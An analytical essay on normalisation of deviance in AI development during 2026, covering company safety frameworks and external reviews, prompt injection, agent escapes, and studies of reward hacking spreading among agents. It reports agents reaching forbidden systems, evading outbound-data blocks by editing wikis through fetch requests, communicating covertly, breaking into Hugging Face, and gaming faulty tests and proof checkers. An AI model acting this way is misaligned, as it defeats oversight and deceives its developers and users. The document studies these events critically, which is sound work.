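The new policy replaced fixed commitments with public reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and outsiders sometimes review. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the first report, from February. It did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

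In October METR reviewed the second report's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the safeguards or the way Anthropic had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

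A safety argument that relies on a model's limited capability gets weaker as models improve. A climbing club whose members have never gone higher than two metres can truthfully report that no anchor failure has killed anyone, but that record doesn't show that their anchors would hold on a cliff. If Anthropic's rating stays at "low" for the next few models, it will matter a great deal whether the reasons for it have changed.

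The review was light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. This is some evidence that the arrangement can produce real criticism, although one case doesn't show what would happen to a more damaging finding.

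### An alarm that went off early

The best evidence against drift at Anthropic concerns a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The company considers it crossed if AI helps double the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings two years of progress at the earlier pace. A faster pace due only to more staff or computing power doesn't count. The concern is that models that speed up research will produce better models, which will speed it up further, until safety work can't keep up.

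On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its public share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had not observed such an acceleration in current models, and the day before, it had written that its newest released model did not seem to have met the threshold.

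Anthropic treated an expectation of acceleration in research as sufficient, as its policy allows, instead of waiting for proof. This is almost the reverse of the night before the Challenger launch, when the engineers had to prove that the joint would fail. Waiting would have been risky because evidence about the pace of research arrives late. In an earlier version of the same filing, the company admitted that it had previously missed a significant acceleration until afterwards.

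Anthropic's record in the months before the announcement was less impressive. In August it had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version of that report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, so the public statement was true by a margin of 1.5 per cent. This recalls the thin margins in NASA's O-ring reviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

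Anthropic had also revised the definition in July. Under the new version, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. The company reasoned that progress would then be unlikely to accelerate out of control. The change made the threshold harder to cross in that situation, but it was still crossed four months later.

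Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR interviewed employees and had about eleven weeks of access to company data, far more access than it had for the October review. Companies selling shares face legal penalties for hiding serious risks from investors, so the law may have prompted some of Anthropic's openness.

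Crossing a threshold now leads to measures that are modest compared with the old pause. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' goals and further public reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that by 6 October it had already finished part of this work, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of its target. Non-binding goals can evidently still lead to results. But when Anthropic crossed a threshold under the old rules, it had to have its safeguards ready or stop, and now it doesn't have to stop. NASA's launch constraint on the booster joint weakened in a similar way, although NASA never announced the change.

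### Products that trust unreliable output

Drift can also happen in the everyday use of AI, where no framework applies. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an essay applying Vaughan's idea to products built on language models. These models do not reliably follow instructions, and an attacker can make this worse by prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Companies still let model output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or stop having people check. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger as writing that organisations mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security.

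Letting AI systems act on untrusted input without checking it fits Vaughan's concept better than the framework revisions do. The old standard is clear, because programmers have long known not to let software do this. Companies could drop the rule without announcing it. Willison, a software developer who had worried about the same problem for some time, asked whether anybody would care before prompt injection did serious and widely reported economic damage.

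In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made headlines because their models, while under test or in training, had reached systems they were not supposed to touch, without any outside attacker tricking them into it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three such incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. The company blamed poor operational security and its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Within about a month, it had changed some of its practices and was planning an independent review by METR. These changes count as learning under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because they followed directly from safety evidence.

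In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) infers that OpenAI let its agents fetch web pages but blocked most attempts to send data. The company seems to have assumed, reasonably enough, that fetching a page could not change it. But some very old wiki software lets a visitor edit a page with the same kind of request that normally only fetches one, and the agents found wikis that used it. Any engineer might make this mistake once. It would be normalisation of deviance if people at OpenAI had already seen agents getting round the barriers and come to regard it as normal.

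### What OpenAI knew before July 2026

OpenAI agents began posting on a dormant German programming wiki on 24 May 2026, using it to share answers and tips with one another. Activity surged on 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack on 19 July. If it knew about the wiki in June, by then it had known for about four weeks that its agents were communicating in ways nobody had authorised.

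The independent researchers who uncovered the episode think OpenAI probably did know. They found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki, which they traced to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. The timing is suggestive, but the agents' job may simply have ended, and the burst in July shows that the route was still open. Reuters, which Willison quotes, cited anonymous sources in reporting on 4 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". This suggests they learned of it in the summer, perhaps after the Hugging Face attack. Nolan notes that OpenAI has not stated what it knew or when, so it remains an inference that the company knew before July.

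OpenAI knew about the incident but confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked whether there had been similar cases, and one of them complained that OpenAI had refused to answer. Reuters also reported that some investigators inside the company wanted to look more widely at what agents had been doing but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Willison calls that denial narrow, but finds a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was on public websites.

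If Reuters is right, this was ordinary concealment rather than structural secrecy, in which nobody hides anything. Better reporting lines would not fix the concealment.

OpenAI's public explanation resembles normalisation more closely. The company described the wiki incident as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. NASA's managers likewise treated falling foam as less urgent because it was "in-family", meaning similar to problems they had seen before. When agents help one another to cheat across thousands of messages, the cause may be the same as when a single agent cheats on a test, but the behaviour is harder to contain.

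OpenAI had a point about the missing standard, since no law in the United States required it to report the episode. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but did not say when. OpenAI promised to publish its own reporting framework within weeks. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure would not be enough and that the law should cover such cases.

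### Drift from what?

The lack of a standard is also the main objection to the diagnosis. NASA's engineers had a design under which no gas was supposed to reach the rings. AI developers are inventing their standards as they go, so a company can present as progress any revision that a critic calls deviant. Barkett and colleagues grant that without a mature standard, common industry practice becomes the baseline.

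The objection is stronger against some charges than others. Anthropic departed from its pause commitment, which was a dated, written standard. Rehberger's complaint is also based on an older rule. But there has never been an agreed limit on how much catastrophic risk a developer may impose on everyone else, so nobody can show that the tolerated level has risen. "Low" and "very low" in a risk report do not correspond to any stated number of expected deaths.

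Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reply in effect that the standard exists and AI companies have ignored it. They point to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level people accept in daily life. He thought that engineers should estimate a risk and that society, through its elected representatives, should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now make that decision themselves. They also accuse the companies of borrowing terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and weakening their meanings.

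By this account, the companies haven't drifted from a standard, because they never adopted one. Even the 2023 frameworks fell short of what builders of reactors and weapons have to show. Khlaaf and West write mainly about military uses of AI, and they regard fears of an existential disaster as speculative. A limit like Starr's is easier to apply where engineers can count valve and pump failures than where the danger is an event that has never happened. But Khlaaf and West's point about who decides still holds. A government could set a maximum probability of catastrophe even if developers could only estimate roughly whether they were below it, and those estimates could then at least be compared with a fixed limit.

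The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would question whether frontier developers' promises deserve this much attention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They think most of the danger depends on how people deploy AI, and that regulators in each industry can deal with much of it, as they do with other technologies. On this view, it would matter much more if a hospital stopped checking its software's advice than if a developer dropped a promise to pause training.

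The incidents of 2026 give some support to each side. OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing and training, before any customer had deployed them, so rules that apply only from deployment would have come too late. But the agents got out through an old weakness in web software and a badly configured barrier, both ordinary security problems with well-known remedies.

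## Warnings from AI researchers since 2023 and what followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. No frontier developer paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

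The table compares that letter with five later statements. The Future of Life Institute also organised the October 2025 statement. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, organised the May 2023 and November 2026 statements. The other two came from people who worked or had worked at AI companies.

| Date | Who signed | What they said or asked for | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Eventually over 30,000 people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio | A pause of at least six months in training models beyond GPT-4 | Nobody paused; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical nuance |
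| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed |
| June 2024 | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A right to warn the public about risks without retaliation | OpenAI said it valued debate and had an anonymous hotline |
| October 2025 | Over 800 people at first, including Bengio | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | The heads of the leading developers did not sign, and development continued |
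| July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of leading developers | US government help in building the means to slow AI down if necessary | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours |
| November 2026 | Over 1,000 people within a week | Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" | Anthropic's shares began trading the next day |

Company leaders endorsed the statements of May 2023 and July 2026, neither of which required any company to act immediately. The July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", called for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", in the words of Fortune (2026). Statements that demanded a halt, a ban or more freedom for employees were received less favourably.

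### A resignation, an essay and three dismissals

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes him as writing that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

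Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is good evidence that he was sincere. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. His warning was therefore a forecast, and nobody could confirm it by searching the company's files. He also wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". People who remember "could" as "will" may hold it against him if 2030 passes without a catastrophe, as the managers of the chemical plant held five uneventful years against their engineer.

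The head of Anthropic's alignment work publicly echoed his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful AI with human values, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Millar (2026) reports in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that many other AI researchers also echoed him.

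Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress. Coxon may have hastened it, but Anthropic had already promised at the start of the month to say more about pacing. The reasons Amodei (2026) gave were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

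Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would make a slowdown easier to verify but does not require one. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

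Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed on social media that development should be slower, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). The US government did not support a slowdown. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump agreed that month to share information about AI dangers with China's president, Xi Jinping, but told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

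On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It called the matter a breach of trust but gave no details.

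Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in after the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

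Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Judging between them would require seeing the messages and the exact rule. Meanwhile, other employees have to guess what is safe to tell an evaluator, and the cautious ones may say less. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement.

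The Center for AI Safety published a statement about Anthropic on 18 November. In it, the center accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported that month. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unconditional commitment to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI to develop faster.

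### Who slowed down, and for how long

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI did so again in September.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What stayed on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Its largest planned run of this kind |
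| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Some high-risk training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Internet access during training |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI attributed the first pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills in its safety framework. The company also began to monitor more of its training, using computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that being monitored.

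Anthropic's pause was less visible. In mid-August the company said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks after incidents reported in late July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the training had resumed by then. The dates suggest that some training was already paused when the company made its mid-August statement. A secret pause can't encourage rivals to hold back, whatever its effect on safety.

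OpenAI announced its second pause in late September. Condon links it to the discovery that the company's agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Reuters instead reports, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, published by KSL, that an internal model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed on 1 October and announced this three weeks later. If the pause began when the company announced it, it lasted about six days.

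OpenAI's two pauses therefore add up to about three weeks. Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. OpenAI's slowdown went beyond those three weeks, since its largest run stayed on hold for longer and some research had to wait for more secure computers. But by November the company was offering GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, and that month Anthropic announced that it expected AI to double the pace of its own progress. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* accused the companies of merely claiming to support a coordinated slowdown while they continued to train and release models.

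It is hard to say how much the employees' statement contributed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked on X whether the summer pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". OpenAI's explanation mentions the attack and the new model but not the statement. Perhaps the attack caused the pause, and the statement made the pause less risky to admit to customers and investors.

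### When the people in charge give the warning

The engineers who doubted Challenger's seals could not get their warning to the people at the top of NASA, but in AI the people at the top are giving the warning themselves. Silence and structural secrecy therefore cannot be the main reason that development continues. A clean record cannot be the main reason either, because there were break-ins throughout the summer.

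Competition explains more of why laboratories have not paused. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that one laboratory pausing alone would change who was in the lead without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic wanted (Quartz, 2026). Months earlier, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. The climbing club secretary had the same reasons for continuing without the anchor check.

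Competition also helps explain why the companies paused when they did. An agent that breaks into another company's computers can drive away its developer's customers and investors and lead to lawsuits, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares. The company responsible bears much of that harm, so it has a selfish reason to fix the problem, but it has much less reason to slow down alone to prevent a global catastrophe.

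Several AI leaders have asked for a rule that would bind everybody, but asking committed them to little while the president was refusing to act. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) notes the complaint that the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. Any company can stop on its own, as the complaint implies, but Amodei points out that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

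Anthropic's offer to let evaluators work inside the company is more convincing, although its value depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions.

### Do AI researchers privately want to slow down?

Most employees could still want a slower pace while each believed that the others did not. To detect such pluralistic ignorance, a survey has to ask people both what they think and what they believe their peers think, as Prentice and Miller did with student drinkers. The main surveys of opinion on AI ask only for people's own views.

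Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But when asked what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about the future, about a third chose a slower rate, roughly a quarter chose the current rate, and the rest chose a faster one. So the field was openly divided in 2023, with no hidden majority for slowing down. Opinion may have shifted since the break-ins of 2026, and researchers at frontier developers may hold different views from the rest.

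The American public seems more cautious. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its October 2025 statement, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute was campaigning for a ban, so another pollster's wording might have produced a lower figure.

In the July 2026 statement, at least 1,200 employees publicly said a slowdown might be needed. It doesn't show what the employees who didn't sign believe. It also reveals few hidden doubts, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it too, and employees needed little courage to sign alongside their bosses. The June 2024 letter is more revealing because every current OpenAI employee who signed it did so anonymously, which suggests that they feared their employer rather than misjudged what their colleagues thought. An anonymous vote inside each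 company, with both questions on the ballot, could distinguish that fear from a mistake about colleagues' views.

### The case against the warnings

Some critics think the warnings are a sales technique. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to sell shares. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) refers to the long-standing accusation of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by calling it dangerously good.

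A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and the charge of commercial motive applies much more to some of the people giving warnings than to others. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to speak freely, and the November statement attacked Anthropic the day before its shares began trading.

Millar, who writes about AI ethics, objects that talk of extinction draws attention to a disaster that is always in the future and away from the harm AI already does through deception, disinformation and cyberattacks. He calls existential risk "a fervent call to inaction". He thinks regulating these smaller harms would also help prevent larger ones, since catastrophes tend to grow out of several small faults. But the two concerns are compatible. Amodei treated the Hugging Face attack, a present harm, as evidence of a future one.

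Amodei thinks the first warning came too early. A pause in 2023 "made little sense", he writes, because the models were too poor at deceiving people or acting on their own for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the March 2023 letter also asked developers to write shared safety rules and governments to build up oversight. Amodei's second and third steps depend on agreements and inspections of that kind, which take years to set up and do not require models capable of deception.

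Others think the warnings are wrong. Trump considers fears about AI overblown, according to Condon, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly enough for existing institutions to manage most of the danger. The absence of a catastrophe since March 2023 is only weak evidence for their side, because even if the chance of one had been 2 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 93 per cent chance of getting this far without one. The break-ins support the warnings as near misses, since agents escaped their developers' control, although Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

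Companies are still building more powerful models, but this is not evidence for or against the warnings, because competitors in a race would carry on whether or not the warnings were right.

### Effects short of a halt

The warnings may have changed a good deal without stopping any AI developer. Within six months of the May 2023 statement, Anthropic had published its first safety framework and Britain had set up a government institute to test AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, later documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Governments might have created such bodies anyway after the success of ChatGPT, so the statement deserves only part of the credit.

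In August 2026 OpenAI moved part of the burden of proof back to those who want to proceed. It said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it kept its largest run on hold while it gathered that evidence. OpenAI still decides what counts as enough evidence, but outsiders have started to look for mistakes. In October, three weeks after the company resumed training, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, reported that they had found several new weaknesses in its internal systems.

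## Rule-breaking that spreads among AI agents

AI models can also copy rule-breaking from one another. An AI agent is a model that acts on its own over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter or a browser. Developers increasingly run many agents together on one job. Researchers can run the same team of agents hundreds of times and change a single line of what the agents read, which they could not do with a historical event such as the Challenger launch.

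### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a short program and could check it against a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed that test. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at a particular test, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

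Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

That gap may exaggerate the effect of seeing others cheat. These agents seem to have worked in live teams, where a problem that tempted one member to cheat may have tempted the others too. In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting a fixed number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the share of agents that then cheated.

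| OpenAI model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a single accepted cheat caused most of the increase in cheating. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking of models may differ in other settings, since another team that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

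In live teams, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had no example to follow. The agents had read in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and Vaid traced the cheating to that sentence. Lone agents who read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who had an empty record and did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

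Seeing honest work fail can also encourage agents to cheat. In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six teammates submit honest code that failed the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

### Rejections and warnings

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both that cheating is permitted and how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record, 59 (34 per cent) cheated. Approval clearly affects copying, but agents can still learn the method from a rejected cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record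 would stop the spread.

Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than afterwards. An honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. After this warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 per cent if it was labelled "accepted". Boisjoly had a similar problem the night before the Challenger launch, when he argued against five years of formal approvals.

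A second warning also helped. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when one teammate gave a warning, and 2 when there were two warnings.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and nothing had a label. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest ones stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share was 12 per cent at the same point. Cheating passed between neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

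These figures all come from one programming problem. Vaid gave a third of the networks a different problem, and all 3,055 submissions there kept to the rule despite the planted cheater. So even among copies of the same model, a cheat that spreads widely on one task may not spread on another.

### A bad example with nothing to copy

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested how a teammate's example affects agents when it comes with no code and no official approval. They put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three, each with a scripted fourth member. Each agent had its own impossible task, so copying a teammate's solution would not help. The scripted member either said that it had cheated and that everyone did, said that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or stayed silent.

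Overall, 66.2 per cent of agents cheated after the bad example, 62.9 per cent after silence and 55.7 per cent after the good example. The differences are small partly because two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always did. GPT-5.6 Sol had usually set up its cheat before the scripted member spoke, and never read the message. Across the other three models, the rates were 88 per cent after the bad example, 80 per cent after silence and 64 per cent after the good example, so the good example changed behaviour more than the bad one did, compared with silence.

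Some agents also repeated the excuse. When the scripted member had called cheating normal practice, 13.7 per cent of the agents that cheated did the same, compared with 3.4 per cent when it had said nothing. One told its user that it was "following the team's established practice", although that practice consisted of a single chat message from a teammate it had just met. At NASA, by contrast, damaged seals came to seem normal only after years of tests and reviews.

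Other agents objected to the cheating without anyone telling them to. Two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 urged the scripted member in the chat to tell its user what it had done. The two Claude models also told their own users about the scripted member's cheating in 90 per cent of their final reports, while the other models did so in at most 20 per cent.

### A hundred mathematicians

Objectors went further in a Google DeepMind study, which Clark describes in *Import AI 472*. The company set 100 agents, all running its Gemini 3.1 Pro model, to prove 71 mathematical statements, some of which nobody had ever proved. In the instructions, the organisers warned that they would detect any attempt to get round the checking program and give it no credit. Agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read every accepted proof in a shared library.

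After 57 minutes the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the checking program. Its method of exploiting the flaw spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the checks on the other 34 problems.

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, nine readily and five after some hesitation. A larger group of 24 refused and protested, and the remaining 62 never noticed because the problems ran out so quickly. One objector filed formal bug reports and announced in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. Another told everyone on the public board that the event was "a sham", and several proposed technical repairs.

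None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was reading the channel for complaints, and agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library. Ana would recognise the position of the agents who objected, who were right and had allies but couldn't reach anyone with the power to act.

The five agents that changed their minds did so for two reasons. First, they saw false proofs pass and enter the library, which gave them social proof, and they saw that the cheats went unpunished, so they concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. Second, they were losing problems to the cheats. Each problem disappeared once an agent had solved it, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and have a cheat take the problem first. This single case study can't show how often such a group would divide in the same way.

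### Following the majority

Cheating improves an agent's score, so it is hard to tell how much of the cheating is due to other agents' example. Researchers have therefore also studied choices with little or nothing at stake. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six leading models to fill in a missing word, repeating each question a hundred times to see how often the model chose each option. They then told the model that a number of other participants had all picked the option it had chosen less often.

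When other participants used a word the model sometimes produced by itself, one participant raised the model's use of it by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. Nearly all the increase came with the first five. If the word meant something quite different from the model's own choice, even ten participants made no difference. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest, but did not test, that someone could still move a model a long way through a series of small steps, much as the accepted damage to the shuttle's seals grew from flight to flight.

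The number of agents also affects what a group settles on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) studied this by pairing agents at random. Each agent picked one of two words and scored points if its partner picked the same one. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds. Groups often strengthened a preference the agents already had, but sometimes they created one where single agents had none, or settled on the word that single agents liked less. One model preferred the first of two words when it played alone, but groups of six or more tended to agree on the second.

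As groups grew, chance mattered less, until every run ended with the same word. According to NERDS (2026), the Copenhagen research group of one co-author, this took as few as two agents for some combinations of model and words, and around ten thousand for others. A developer that tests one agent, or a team of ten, may learn little about how a thousand would behave. However, the very large groups were simulations based on the models' measured choices, and nobody had forbidden either word, so choosing one broke no rule.

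A group can also keep an opinion after the agents who introduced it have gone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, let 50 copies of a model choose repeatedly between two opinions, each time seeing what all the others had chosen. Starting from an even split, the group always moved to the same side. When 90 per cent began on the other side, it nearly always stayed there. Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion could switch the group's opinion permanently, even after the researchers removed those agents. On a different question, where the model had a stronger preference, 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

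### The Hugging Face incident

Laboratory groups like these don't show what agents do when nobody has designed the situation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the three outside researchers OpenAI had invited in, two of them from METR, studied how so many agents came to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

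OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Many had a task that was impossible to complete in the required way, and were looking for clues at Hugging Face about how the scoring worked so that they could pass anyway.

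Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the reasons that 100 agents who joined during the busiest hour gave. An agent could have several reasons, including the following.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Resources or login details that the group could share | 66 |
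| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping their peers or the group | 21 |

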